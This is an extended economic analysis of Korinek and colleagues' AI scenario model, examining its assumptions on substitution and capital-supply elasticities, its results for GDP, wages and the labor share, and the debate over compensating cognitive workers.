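The contributions closely match the reported gap in the modest and substantial scenarios. In the extreme scenario, they exceed it by about one point because average weights are a rough approximation when income shares change so much.

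The simulations calculate the exact effect on GDP using the paper's Proposition 1, which reduces the production side of the model to one unknown, the rental rate of capital. For any rental rate, its equations give the labor share, the wage, output per worker and the amount of capital firms want. The solution is the rental rate at which firms want exactly as much capital as its owners supply. In the substantial scenario, that rate is 4.6 percent above the no-AI path, and output per worker is about 9 percent above it. Under Proposition 1, workers can change occupations freely. The frictions the model adds later reduce the GDP gain over the no-AI path to 8.3 percent.

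The GDP gain depends heavily on the automation share. If that share were zero and everything else stayed the same, the TFP gain would still be 0.029, but the GDP gain would fall from about 9 percent to under 5 percent. The paper does not report this case, but it follows from the same equations. Two forecasters who agree about AI's effect on TFP could therefore differ by about a factor of two on the GDP gain if they assume different automation shares.

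GDP also overstates the gain, because some of the output only replaces worn-out capital. The model assumes depreciation of 5 percent a year and a capital stock worth 3.5 years of GDP. On those figures, replacing the additional capital in the substantial scenario costs about 2.4 percent of no-AI GDP, more than a quarter of the gain. The true cost is probably higher, because much of that capital would be computing equipment, which becomes obsolete faster than buildings.

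### How much the elasticity matters

Korinek and colleagues rerun their scenarios with different values for capital supply and wage rigidity, but not for σ. Their value of 0.5 for σ comes from an estimate by Anders Humlum for three broad groups of occupations. They acknowledge that other estimates are above one, including some based on occupations.

Jones, one of the paper's authors, used a lower value of σ, 0.3, in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). That paper starts from studies of how easily capital replaces labor in the economy as a whole, most of which find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. When capital gets cheaper, firms demand more of the tasks that machines already do and also hand additional tasks to machines. The measured elasticity includes both responses, while σ covers only the first, so σ must be lower.

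Jones notes, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Computers' share of US business income rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent even as computing power kept growing. An elasticity below one predicts a falling share, though the earlier rise suggests that new uses can outweigh this effect for a while.

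Jones and Tonetti's historical results also cast some doubt on a σ of 0.5. They split US productivity growth since 1950 into the part that comes from machines improving faster than people and a remainder, which includes people getting better at given tasks. With σ at 0.3, the remainder is at most −0.1 percent a year. With σ at 0.5, it is at most −0.9 percent, which would mean that people became steadily worse at their work or something else reduced productivity. That favors a lower σ, but only if the automation rates are right. Jones and Tonetti estimated them by having ChatGPT's research tool judge when machines took over each task. If the true rates were half as high, the remainder at σ = 0.3 could be as high as 1.1 percent a year.

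For 2030, the choice of σ matters little as long as tasks are complements. The next table shows solutions to the paper's equations at three values of σ, with 1.5 representing the estimates above one. These calculations are not in the paper. They leave out unemployment and new ideas, so GDP in the extreme scenario is well above the 32.4 percent the paper reports.

| Gap from the no-AI path in 2030, percent | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.5 |
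|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, substantial | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| GDP, substantial | 8.7 | 8.9 | 10.4 |
| TFP, extreme | 12.2 | 13.0 | 18.5 |
| GDP, extreme | 42 | 43 | 59 |

In the substantial scenario, only 7.2 percent of spending gets cheaper, and by a limited amount, so the other tasks hold back little growth. In the extreme scenario, an elasticity above one would add a lot to GDP, but lowering the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3 would still change little. The assumptions about how much work AI does and how much it saves matter far more.

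That changes when AI's effects become very large. *Comment on Barnett 2025* criticizes a calculation by Barnett in which AI increases the remote workforce a thousandfold. Output rises 300-fold if the elasticity between remote and other work is 10, but only 1.5 to 3 times if it is 0.5. Proposition 1 does not determine which value to use. It is exact for an economy in which σ stays constant however large the change, but nobody has observed an economy change that much.

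### The dispute over weak links

Many economists expect weak links to keep growth slow for decades, while many people who work on AI expect growth to accelerate soon. Jones and Tonetti make the economists' case with a thought experiment. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP. If AI did all of it with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than 20 percent with σ at 0.3 and by 50 percent with σ at 0.5.

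These figures assume that the remaining tasks keep the same workers and machines as before. This helps explain why they seem hard to reconcile with the extreme scenario, in which GDP rises by 32 percent even though AI does only about half of cognitive work. If the replaced workers all moved into the remaining human tasks, a simple extension of the authors' formula would give a gain of nearly 50 percent at σ = 0.3 and 100 percent at σ = 0.5. The extreme scenario includes some of this movement, as well as a capital stock that is 56 percent larger.

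Jones and Tonetti also simulate the long run, as machines gradually take over more tasks. If automation continues as it has across US business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is then 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In an earlier draft, the output gain was 19 percent. If all machines instead improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. It then explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

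In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that this model treats innovation as improving all tasks together. Companies have strong reasons to aim research at the tasks that hold them back, because improvements there are worth most. Coey adds that AI may act as a digital workforce that grows with investment, and that parameters fitted to past decades may no longer hold. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought similarly questions using economists' elasticities for AI research, where it expects labor and computing power to replace each other more easily.

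Another reply is that weak links do limit growth, but human work will not be the weak link for long. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario of a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. The blog's author expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030. After that, shortages of things such as energy would limit growth, and the elasticity between human and automated tasks would no longer matter. This forecast depends on robots improving very quickly, but the author's main evidence is AI's progress on cognitive benchmarks, which may not carry over to physical work.

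The two sides can disagree this much while using similar elasticities. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes GATE, a model whose default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6. GATE still produces enormous accelerations within five years, usually even with much stricter bottlenecks. Epoch AI itself considers this result too aggressive to be plausible. The two sides disagree mainly about how many tasks AI will take over, and how soon.

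The sceptics and the optimists are closer on that point than their forecasts suggest. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only once automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. In GATE, growth exceeds 30 percent a year only if AI automates roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. In the extreme scenario, automation reaches only 27 percent of labor tasks in 2030, and the growth rate is 15.4 percent, about half of GATE's 30 percent.

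## Capital supply and the average wage

Additional capital accounts for more than half of the GDP gain in each of the model's scenarios. How readily the economy can supply it also determines how workers and owners of capital divide the productivity gain.

### The supply schedule

Korinek and colleagues describe the supply of capital with one equation:

Δ ln K = ε × Δ ln r

Here K is the capital stock, r is the rental rate, Δ is the gap from the no-AI path, and ε is the elasticity of capital supply. Without AI, using $100 of capital for a year costs $11.50, of which $5 covers depreciation and $6.50 is the owner's net return. At the model's ε of 3, a net return of 7.5 percent instead of 6.5 percent would mean roughly 26 percent more capital.

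At ε = 0, the capital stock would not respond to AI. An infinite ε describes a small country that can borrow any amount on world markets without affecting the return.

The schedule comes from Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*. Textbook growth models have a single representative household, which keeps saving as long as the return exceeds its discount rate, a measure of its impatience. In the long run the return always falls back to that rate, so the supply of capital is infinitely elastic. Moll and his coauthors instead assume many households that build up wealth and sometimes lose all of it, for instance because a business fails or a fortune passes to an heir who spends it. Other households have to keep accumulating to replace the lost wealth, and they do so only if the return stays above their discount rate. In the simplest version of their model,

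return = discount rate + (rate of wealth loss × reluctance to shift consumption over time × capital's net share of income).

Automation raises the last term and therefore raises the return permanently.

In Moll and colleagues' calibration, a rise of one percentage point in the return increases the capital stock by about 50 percent, measured in logs, which implies an ε of about 6 (50 × 0.115). They call this value conservative because much of the evidence points to a less elastic supply. It is also a long-run value that their model economy takes decades to reach, so Korinek and his coauthors halve it to 3. They acknowledge that this is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose a relatively high value because automated cognitive work runs mostly on computing equipment, which companies finance in a world market and can build in a year or two. The value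 of 3 is a judgment between the two benchmarks and uses no data on AI investment.

### How the wage and the rental rate share the gain

Suppose the economy produces $100 of output with $60 of labor and $40 of capital. In the substantial scenario, AI lowers the cost of producing that output by about $3.20. All income goes either to workers or to owners of capital, so the $3.20 has to appear as a higher wage, a higher rental rate or both. Additional capital does not change this sum, because it earns what it adds to output. In symbols,

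s_L × Δ ln w + s_K × Δ ln r ≈ s_L × m × d × a

where w is the wage, and s_L and s_K are the labor and capital shares, 0.6 and 0.4. Each 1 percent on the rental rate takes 40 cents, which is two thirds of a percent of the $60 that goes to labor.

If the rental rate did not change, workers would receive the whole gain, and the wage would rise by 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.054 in logs, or 5.5 percent. With ε at 3, the rental rate rises 4.6 percent, or 0.045 in logs. About $1.80 of the $3.20 then goes to capital, and the approximation gives a wage gain of 2.4 percent, compared with an exact gain of 1.9 percent.

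The automation share, the reinstatement ratio and the elasticity of substitution affect the average wage only through the rental rate, for which the paper gives the approximation

Δ ln r ≈ [m × d × a + ((1 − ρ) − (1 − σ) × a) × ψ × m × d / s_K] / (ε + σ / s_L).

The numerator is the additional capital that firms would want at the old rental rate. In the substantial scenario it is 0.172 in logs. Just under a third of this comes from the productivity gain, since a larger economy uses more capital, and the rest comes from automation. The denominator is 3.83 because a 1 percent higher rental rate raises the supply of capital by 3 percent and lowers demand by 0.83 percent. Dividing 0.172 by 3.83 gives the 0.045 used above.

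### When AI lowers the average wage

The average wage falls below its no-AI path if the rising rental rate absorbs more than the whole productivity gain. Combining the two equations shows that this happens when ε is below

ε* ≈ (1 / s_L) × [s_K − σ + ψ × ((1 − ρ) / a − (1 − σ))].

The affected mass and the diffusion share cancel out, so to a first approximation the threshold depends on what kind of AI the economy adopts rather than how much. More automation raises the threshold, while new human tasks and larger savings per instance lower it. For the substantial scenario, the formula gives a threshold of (1/0.6) × [−0.1 + 0.75 × (0.75/0.45 − 0.5)] = 1.29.

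The next table compares the formula with exact thresholds, which are not in the paper but follow from its Proposition 1 if everyone is employed.

| Scenario | Threshold by the formula | Exact threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Substantial | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Extreme | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The formula works well for the modest scenario but badly for the extreme one. It implies that the extreme scenario is safer for wages than the substantial one, because AI saves more on each instance. At ε = 1, it predicts a wage gain of about half a percent in the extreme scenario, whereas the paper's simulation shows a loss of 9.2 percent. One reason is that the formula holds capital's share of income at 40 percent, but the share rises. Once it reaches 55 percent, each 1 percent increase in the rental rate lowers the wage by about 1.2 percent instead of two thirds of a percent. The formula also uses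 the first-order productivity gain, which is too high for savings this large.

All three exact thresholds are below the model's value of 3, but the extreme scenario's is fairly close to it. The simulations are slightly more favorable than the table because they average wages only over people who still have jobs, and because cognitive wages fall slowly. Interpolating between the paper's results suggests that the average wage falls if ε is below about 1.5 in the substantial scenario and 1.7 in the extreme one.

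### So-so automation

The term (1 − ρ) / a in the formula becomes very large when the saving is small. Suppose AI could review a contract for $98 instead of $100. A firm would still automate the review. It would save only $2, but the $98 would go to capital instead of a lawyer. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. It displaces workers about as much as better technology would, but creates little new income to raise wages.

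With the other inputs of the substantial scenario and ε at 3, the average wage falls if the gain per instance is less than about 0.29 in logs, a cost saving of 25 percent. That threshold is close to the model's lowest starting value, 0.30. With a gain of 0.14, as in the customer-support trial by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, the average wage would end up nearly 2 percent below its no-AI path. These figures also come from solving the paper's equations. The trial measured help for workers, not automation, so it does not show that automated work saves so little. But field evidence does include gains in the range where the average wage could rise or fall.

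Korinek and colleagues give a more severe example. It combines the substantial scenario's AI use and gain per instance with the extreme scenario's automation share, reinstatement ratio and job-search difficulty, and sets ε at 1. GDP rises 7.2 percent above its no-AI path, but keeping the income of cognitive occupations at its no-AI level would take 84 percent of that gain.

Moll and colleagues find a similar pattern when they apply their model to the United States between 1980 and 2014. They assume that automation cut costs by 30 percent on the tasks it took over and that it alone raised the capital share from 34.5 to about 43 percent, although they recognize other causes, such as rising markups. In the model, productivity rises only 2.5 percent, the return to wealth goes from 6.5 to 7.2 percent, and the average wage eventually settles 1 percent lower.

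### Why other economists expect wages to rise

Many economists doubt that technology can lower the average wage, for reasons Caselli and Manning (2017) give in *Robot Arithmetic*. Their argument assumes constant returns to scale, competitive markets and an unchanged interest rate. If there is one type of good and one type of worker, any technology that raises output from the same inputs must raise the wage. Because capital is reproducible, investment adds machines until their return falls back to its original level, and the gain goes to labor, the only input in fixed supply. With many types of goods and workers, some workers can lose, but the average wage still rises as long as investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. In the published version, Caselli and Manning (2019) note that the data support this price condition.

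The model of Korinek and his coauthors agrees with this result when ε is infinite. It departs from the result only by letting the return to capital rise. Caselli and Manning showed in 2017 that such a rise could lower wages, but said they did not see why new technology would raise the interest rate. One reason is the wealth losses in *Uneven Growth*. Another is that the scenarios end after three and a half years, whereas Caselli and Manning compare economies that have finished adjusting.

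Their working paper also describes an exception that may matter for AI. If machines depend on another resource in fixed supply, such as a rare earth, the gain can go to the owners of that resource instead of to workers.

### Results at four elasticities

The paper reruns two scenarios with different values of ε and leaves everything else unchanged. The figures are percentage differences from the no-AI path in 2030, except for the net return and the labor share.

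| Scenario and ε | GDP | Average wage | Capital stock | Net return, percent a year | Labor share, percent of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial, 1 | 6.4 | −1.6 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 55.1 |
| Substantial, 3 | 8.3 | 2.1 | 13.8 | 7.0 | 56.1 |
| Substantial, 6 | 9.1 | 3.7 | 15.7 | 6.8 | 56.5 |
| Substantial, infinite | 10.0 | 5.6 | 18.2 | 6.5 | 57.0 |
| Extreme, 1 | 21.3 | −9.2 | 33.5 | 10.3 | 41.2 |
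| Extreme, 3 | 32.4 | 9.7 | 56.3 | 8.3 | 45.2 |
| Extreme, 6 | 37.2 | 18.3 | 67.1 | 7.5 | 46.9 |
| Extreme, infinite | 43.3 | 30.1 | 82.2 | 6.5 | 49.1 |

GDP rises substantially at every elasticity, but the average wage can rise or fall. In the extreme scenario at ε = 1, AI reduces the average wage by more than it would have grown otherwise, leaving it about 4 percent lower in 2030 than in mid-2026. People who agree on everything about AI itself could therefore still disagree about whether it raises or lowers average pay, if they assume different elasticities.

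### How fast companies are building AI capital

Spending on AI infrastructure has grown very quickly. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from plans of about $640 billion in January. The research firm TrendForce puts 2026 spending by these four companies, Oracle and four Chinese companies at $957 billion, more than double the 2025 figure, and forecasts over $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

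This supports the paper's claim that companies can expand computing capacity within a year or two. But the model's ε applies to the whole capital stock, which is worth 3.5 years of GDP, or more than $105 trillion. The nine companies' spending in 2026 is less than 1 percent of that. If their spending reaches $1.5 trillion in 2027 and then grows 60 percent a year, the rate TrendForce forecasts for 2027, it would total about $8 trillion from mid-2026 to the end of 2029, or 8 percent of the stock. The modest scenario needs a capital stock 2.3 percent larger than without AI, the substantial scenario 13.8 percent and the extreme scenario 56.3 percent.

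The comparison is rough because the $8 trillion includes spending in China, equipment that will wear out before 2030 and projects the companies would have undertaken without AI. But it leaves out power plants and investment by all other firms, which would also grow in a richer economy. Even so, the modest scenario's capital looks easy to supply, while the substantial scenario's would require an investment boom well beyond the cloud companies.

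The extreme scenario is much harder to reconcile with ε = 3. Its additional capital is worth about two years of GDP, and the economy would have to build most of it in 2028 and 2029. In the model, investment without AI takes about 24 percent of GDP. Investment in 2029 would be about 44 percent of GDP in the substantial scenario and close to all of GDP in the extreme one, according to a rough calculation from the paper's equations. The model allows for finance from abroad, but other countries would presumably want AI capital too. A lower elasticity seems more realistic for the extreme scenario, which makes its 9.7 percent wage gain one of the paper's less secure results.

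Supply also appears to be tight already. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes part of the increase forecast for 2027 to more expensive components, so the quantity of equipment is growing more slowly than spending. If such price increases lasted, they would weaken the condition on which Caselli and Manning's result depends.

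### Objections to a single supply schedule

The model has only one kind of capital, so a shortage of AI chips raises the cost of offices and trucks by the same percentage as the cost of chips. The model therefore probably exaggerates how much a shortage confined to computing would lower wages. In the substantial scenario, automated instances account for about 4 percent of total spending. If only the capital used for them became 10 percent more expensive, the average wage would fall by about 0.7 percent. If all capital became 10 percent more expensive, the average wage would fall by almost ten times as much. Even with a separate market for computing, wages could still be harmed if chips stayed scarce for years or if data centers drew funds away from other investment.

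Separating the two kinds of capital does not by itself improve the outlook for workers. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) distinguishes robots from traditional capital and assumes that only capitalists and skilled workers save. In its benchmark model, automation raises growth and inequality, and lowers real wages in the short run.

The schedule also leaves out the time that saving takes. The capital stock in a given month depends only on that month's rental rate, as if savers and builders had already responded to it. In reality, ε would be close to zero in the first months after a surge in demand and would rise over the following years. This omission matters most in the extreme scenario, where AI use grows fastest just before 2030.

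Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model also lacks a link between economic growth and the return to capital. Adding one could raise the return substantially. In standard growth theory, people who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that income now, so they save only if the return is higher. With the preferences that Moll and colleagues assume, each additional percentage point of permanent growth raises the return by two points. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 percent a year, but the net return rises by less than two points. The two-for-one rule would overstate the effect of a brief acceleration in growth. Korinek and colleagues plan to add a link of this kind to a later version.

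Other forces could hold the return down. In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) argued that AI investment pushes up the natural rate of interest, while workers who fear for their jobs push it down by saving more. In the substantial scenario, a net return one percentage point higher than the model predicts would lower the average wage by 5 to 6 percent, more than twice the gain the paper reports.

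## The labor share and total labor income

The average wage can rise without workers as a group earning more, because the average covers only people who still have jobs. Korinek and colleagues report four measures of how workers fare, which can move in different directions. The average wage is what employed people earn on average. The labor share is the part of GDP that goes to workers. Total labor income is everyone's pay added together, so people without work add nothing to it. The cognitive wage bill is the part of that total earned in cognitive occupations.

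| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage, percent above the no-AI path | 0.7 | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| Labor share, percent of income (60 without AI) | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Total labor income, percent above the no-AI path | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Cognitive wage bill, percent above the no-AI path | −0.3 | −4.6 | −31.0 |
| Capital income, percent above the no-AI path | 3.1 | 18.9 | 81.4 |

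In the extreme scenario, workers gain almost 10 percent by the first measure, lose a quarter of their share by the second, and break even by the third.

### The wage identity

The average wage equals output per worker times the labor share. In logs,

Δ ln w = Δ ln(Y/L) + Δ ln s_L

where L is the number of people working. This is true by definition, so any two of the three changes determine the other one. In the substantial scenario, GDP is 8.3 percent above its no-AI path and slightly fewer people produce it, which puts output per worker 0.088 above its path in logs. The labor share is 0.067 lower. The difference is 0.021, the 2.1 percent wage gain in the table.

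Total labor income is the average wage times the number of people working. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7 percent higher but 8.4 percent fewer people work, so total labor income is only about 0.5 percent higher (1.097 × 0.916 ≈ 1.005).

### What moves the labor share

To a first approximation, AI changes the labor share by

Δ ln s_L ≈ −(1 − ρ) × ψ × m × d + (1 − σ) × ψ × m × d × a − (1 − σ) × (s_K / s_L) × Δ ln r.

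The first term covers the pay that automation moves from labor to capital. In the substantial scenario, AI automates 9 percent of labor tasks (0.75 × 0.12), and new human tasks replace a quarter of them, so the term is −0.068. The term does not depend on the gain per instance, because labor loses all the pay for an automated task however little AI saves.

The next term partly offsets this loss, because buyers spend less on a task once automation makes it cheaper. When the price of a review falls from $100 to $64, buyers order about 25 percent more reviews, and their spending falls from $100 to about $80. At an unchanged rental rate, the tasks that machines already did keep their share of spending, so the $20 saved goes to tasks that people do, which have become relatively expensive and are hard to do without. This adds 0.5 × 0.09 × 0.45 = 0.020.

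The last term comes from the rental rate, which rises by 0.045. This makes everything that runs on capital more expensive, and buyers again cut their purchases by a smaller proportion than the price rises. Capital's share of spending therefore rises, which lowers the labor share by 0.5 × (0.4/0.6) × 0.045 = 0.015.

The three terms add up to −0.062, which would lower the labor share from 60 to 56.4 percent, while the paper reports 56.1 percent. The approximation overstates how much spending on automated tasks falls (22.5 percent instead of 20), and it applies the higher rental rate to capital's original 40 percent of income instead of the roughly 43 percent that capital has after automation. The next table removes both errors. Its rows are not in the paper, but they follow from the paper's exact formula and reported capital stocks.

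| Change in the labor share, percentage points | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay that moves to capital, net of new tasks | −0.6 | −4.1 | −16.2 |
| Spending that returns to human tasks | +0.2 | +1.1 | +5.3 |
| Effect of the higher rental rate | −0.2 | −0.9 | −3.9 |
| Labor share in 2030, percent | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |

The signs of both smaller effects depend on the assumption that tasks are complements. If the elasticity of substitution were above one, both effects would change sign and still partly cancel. With an elasticity of 1.5, the paper's equations give a labor share of 55.7 percent in the substantial scenario and about 42 percent in the extreme one. The disputed value of this elasticity therefore matters less for the labor share than the automation share does. If AI only assisted workers in the substantial scenario, with the same savings, the labor share would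 still be 59.7 percent in 2030.

### Why total labor income barely changes in the extreme scenario

Total labor income is the labor share times GDP. In the extreme scenario, the labor share falls from about 0.60 to 0.45, while GDP rises to about 1.32 times its no-AI level. Workers therefore receive 0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60 of no-AI GDP, about the same as they would without AI. Because no-AI GDP grows 2 percent a year, total labor income in 2030 is about 7 percent higher than in mid-2026.

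With unrounded shares, the product is slightly below 0.60, but the paper reports a gain of 0.5 percent. The gap probably comes from shrinking firms, which keep surplus cognitive workers for up to a month and pay them more than the workers add to output. The paper puts this loss at no more than half a percent of GDP.

Essentially all of the GDP gain goes to capital income, which ends up 81 percent above its no-AI path. The capital stock is 56 percent larger and each unit earns 16 percent more (1.56 × 1.16 = 1.81). Most of the increase is income on new capital, which owners have to save or borrow to build, and some of those owners may live abroad. Capital that would have existed without AI earns extra income equal to only about 6.4 percent of no-AI GDP. After subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, capital income roughly doubles.

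Workers break even almost exactly, but this is a coincidence of the chosen parameters. In the paper's runs with other elasticities of capital supply, total labor income (calculated here as the labor share times GDP) is 17 percent below its no-AI path at an elasticity of 1, 7 percent above it at 6, and 17 percent above it if supply is perfectly elastic.

The projected wage gain also depends on the starting labor share, which the model sets at the conventional 60 percent. If it started instead from the official figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, the paper's equations would give an average wage gain of about 4 percent, rather than 6.5 percent, in the extreme scenario with everyone employed. Unemployment on the scale the paper projects would then push total labor income slightly below its no-AI path.

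### The cost of compensating cognitive workers

In the extreme scenario, a great deal of labor income moves from cognitive occupations to other occupations. Cognitive wages are 11.5 percent below their no-AI path and cognitive employment is 21.5 percent below its mid-2026 level, which together make the cognitive wage bill 30.5 percent smaller. The paper's figure is 31 percent because AI had already removed a few cognitive jobs by mid-2026. The wage bill of all other occupations rises by nearly as many dollars as the cognitive wage bill falls, and this increase is more than half of what those other occupations would have earned without AI.

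Korinek and colleagues calculate that fully compensating cognitive occupations for their lost labor income would take about 9 percent of GDP. Without AI, these occupations would have earned 62.4 percent of labor income, or 37.4 percent of GDP. With AI, they earn 31 percent less, a loss equal to 11.6 percent of no-AI GDP. Because GDP is 32.4 percent larger with AI, the transfer would be 11.6 / 1.324 = 8.8 percent of GDP with AI.

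"Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI" adds that the transfer would leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent ahead. This greatly understates the gain. The figure appears to come from subtracting the transfer, 11.6 percent of no-AI GDP, from the 32.4 percent rise in GDP, but that rise is already net of what cognitive workers lose. Owners of capital and other workers together gain about 44 percent of no-AI GDP. After paying for the transfer, they would still gain 32.4 percent of no-AI GDP, leaving them with about 52 percent more income than they would have had without AI.

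The 9 percent figure probably overstates what people lose, because it tracks occupations rather than individuals. An accountant who becomes an electrician no longer counts toward the cognitive wage bill but earns an electrician's wage, which in this scenario is a third higher than it would be without AI. On the paper's figures, roughly 40 percent of the missing cognitive jobs correspond to people who have found work elsewhere. Compensating only people who are out of work or still in cognitive jobs at lower pay would cost about 6.3 percent of GDP.

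Two of the model's simplifications, by contrast, understate workers' losses. In the model, people who change occupation immediately earn the full wage of their new group, whereas in reality they often take a substantial pay cut. Everyone also starts on the same wage, although cognitive workers actually earn more on average and so would lose more.

The calculation also leaves out the economic cost of raising the money for the transfer. The transfer would take 11.6 percent of no-AI GDP, but the extra income on existing capital is only 6.4 percent, so a tax on that income alone could not pay for it. The government would also have to tax the gains of electricians and nurses' aides or the income from new capital, which would discourage people from supplying that capital. A typical estimate of the economic cost of taxation is 40 cents per dollar raised. At that rate, the transfer would cost the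 economy another 3.5 percent of GDP.

### A case with little to share

Compensating cognitive occupations for their lost income looks affordable in the extreme scenario because GDP grows so much. It looks much less affordable in the paper's example that combines the substantial scenario's AI use with the extreme scenario's disruptiveness and a capital supply elasticity of 1. In that example, GDP rises by only 7.2 percent, and restoring those occupations' income takes 84 percent of the gain.

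That transfer is about 6 percent of no-AI GDP. Total labor income, however workers divide it, falls by 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP, so capital income must rise by about 11.5 percent of no-AI GDP.

The paper concludes that compensation in such a case would use up most of the gains. The 84 percent figure has the same accounting problem as before, because it compares the loss with a GDP gain that is already net of that loss. The winners gain about 13 percent of no-AI GDP and would have to give up a little under half of it. That is still a much larger share than in the extreme scenario, where they would give up about a quarter, even though the transfer is smaller. The size of the transfer relative to GDP is therefore a poor guide to how hard it would be to pay.

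### Tabarrok's case that compensation is manageable

Tabarrok replied to the paper in September 2026. He welcomed its result on total labor income, which is also the central point of his own work on redistribution. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) sets out the argument for a ten-year horizon. Suppose GDP per person would grow 2 percent a year without AI and grows at rate g with it. Labor income stays on its no-AI path if the labor share falls no lower than

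60 percent × (1.02 / (1 + g))^10.

That gives 45 percent if growth is 5 percent a year, and 28 percent if it is 10 percent. A forecast with a very low labor share can therefore require only a moderate transfer. If AI displaces three quarters of labor income but growth is 10 percent, the labor share falls to 22.9 percent, and the transfer needed to fully compensate labor is 5.3 percent of GDP. Under a pessimistic view of AI's productivity, growth is 2.1 percent and the share falls only to 56.6 percent, but the transfer is 2.7 percent of GDP. An intermediate case, with 4.1 percent growth and a share of 51.4 percent, requires no transfer.

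When Tabarrok ran the model's scenarios for ten years, only the modest one required a transfer to labor as a whole. He does not explain why, and the result is hard to reconcile with the paper's equations. If AI use in the modest scenario keeps following its curves until mid-2036, the equations give an average wage 2.7 percent above its no-AI path, and unemployment would have to rise a lot to offset that gain.

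A result about labor as a whole does not rebut the paper's point about cognitive workers, because the 9 percent transfer arises in a scenario where total labor income is already intact. Tabarrok accepts that the total hides large losses, but he thinks the paper overstates how hard the adjustment would be. He argues that some of it would happen through retirement and new entrants over ten years. He also argues that governments could compensate workers by changing what they tax, and that they have made large transfers before.

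Workers pay all of a labor tax but only part of a consumption tax. If workers receive 45 percent of GDP and account for 45 percent of consumption, replacing $1 of labor tax with $1 of consumption tax saves them 55 cents. Shifting taxes worth 5 percent of GDP from labor to consumption therefore lowers workers' taxes by 2.75 percent of GDP, without raising total revenue.

The relief grows as the labor share falls. At the substantial scenario's 56 percent, the same dollar would save workers only 44 cents. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, who study fiscal policy under four AI scenarios, particularly value policies that are robust to different outcomes, and this one partly adjusts by itself.

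But the relief from Tabarrok's tax shift would go to all workers in proportion to their pay. In the extreme scenario, workers in cognitive occupations earn only about 43 percent of labor income, so they would receive relief worth roughly 1.2 percent of GDP, about an eighth of what they lose. Most of the rest would go to workers whose pay had already risen. People without jobs would gain nothing from the cut in wage taxes but would still pay the consumption tax. Tabarrok acknowledges that they would need payments.

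Two other limits apply by 2030. His 55-cent figure depends on labor's share of consumption equaling its share of GDP, which he expects only in the long run. While owners are saving heavily to build new capital, workers account for more of consumption and would bear more of the new tax. There would also be less labor tax to remove, since US payroll taxes raise about 6 percent of GDP today but would raise about 4.5 percent in the extreme scenario at unchanged rates. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn more generally that taxes on labor may erode just when the need for redistribution is greatest.

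### Whether such transfers have precedents

Korinek and colleagues compare the 9 percent transfer to Social Security and Medicare combined. The two programs cost a similar 9.4 percent of GDP in 2026, according to the Social Security and Medicare Boards of Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026). That share took more than half a century to grow by 5.3 percentage points, from 4.1 percent in 1972. The extreme scenario would require a new transfer of about 9 percent in three and a half years.

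"Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI" states that transfers on this scale in response to technological change are unprecedented. Tabarrok points to US unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and to Britain's compensation of slaveowners after abolition, which came to roughly 5 percent. Neither contradicts the claim, since both are well below 9 percent and neither was a response to technology. The British payment was also a one-time settlement, whereas cognitive workers would need support for as long as their losses lasted. The examples show that a government can raise and pay out large sums quickly once it decides to, even during a recession, as in the American case, but they are weaker evidence of whether it would decide to.

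On that question, "Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI" cites *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013), which studied the effects of Chinese import competition on 722 local labor markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. For each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, annual wage and salary income fell by about $549 per working-age adult. Government transfers rose by $58 per resident, or $113 per worker, so they replaced at most about a fifth of the lost pay. The federal program for people who lose jobs to trade contributed 23 cents of the $58. Most of the increase came from general programs, such as medical and disability benefits.

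This supports the authors' view that people who lose out are mostly not compensated automatically, though the politics could differ with AI. Import competition hurt particular industrial areas, while cognitive occupations, including management and law, employ most American workers. Losses among so many voters would be harder to ignore. The gains could also be shared by means other than tax and benefit programs. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions sovereign wealth models and equity sharing, which would give workers part of the capital income directly.

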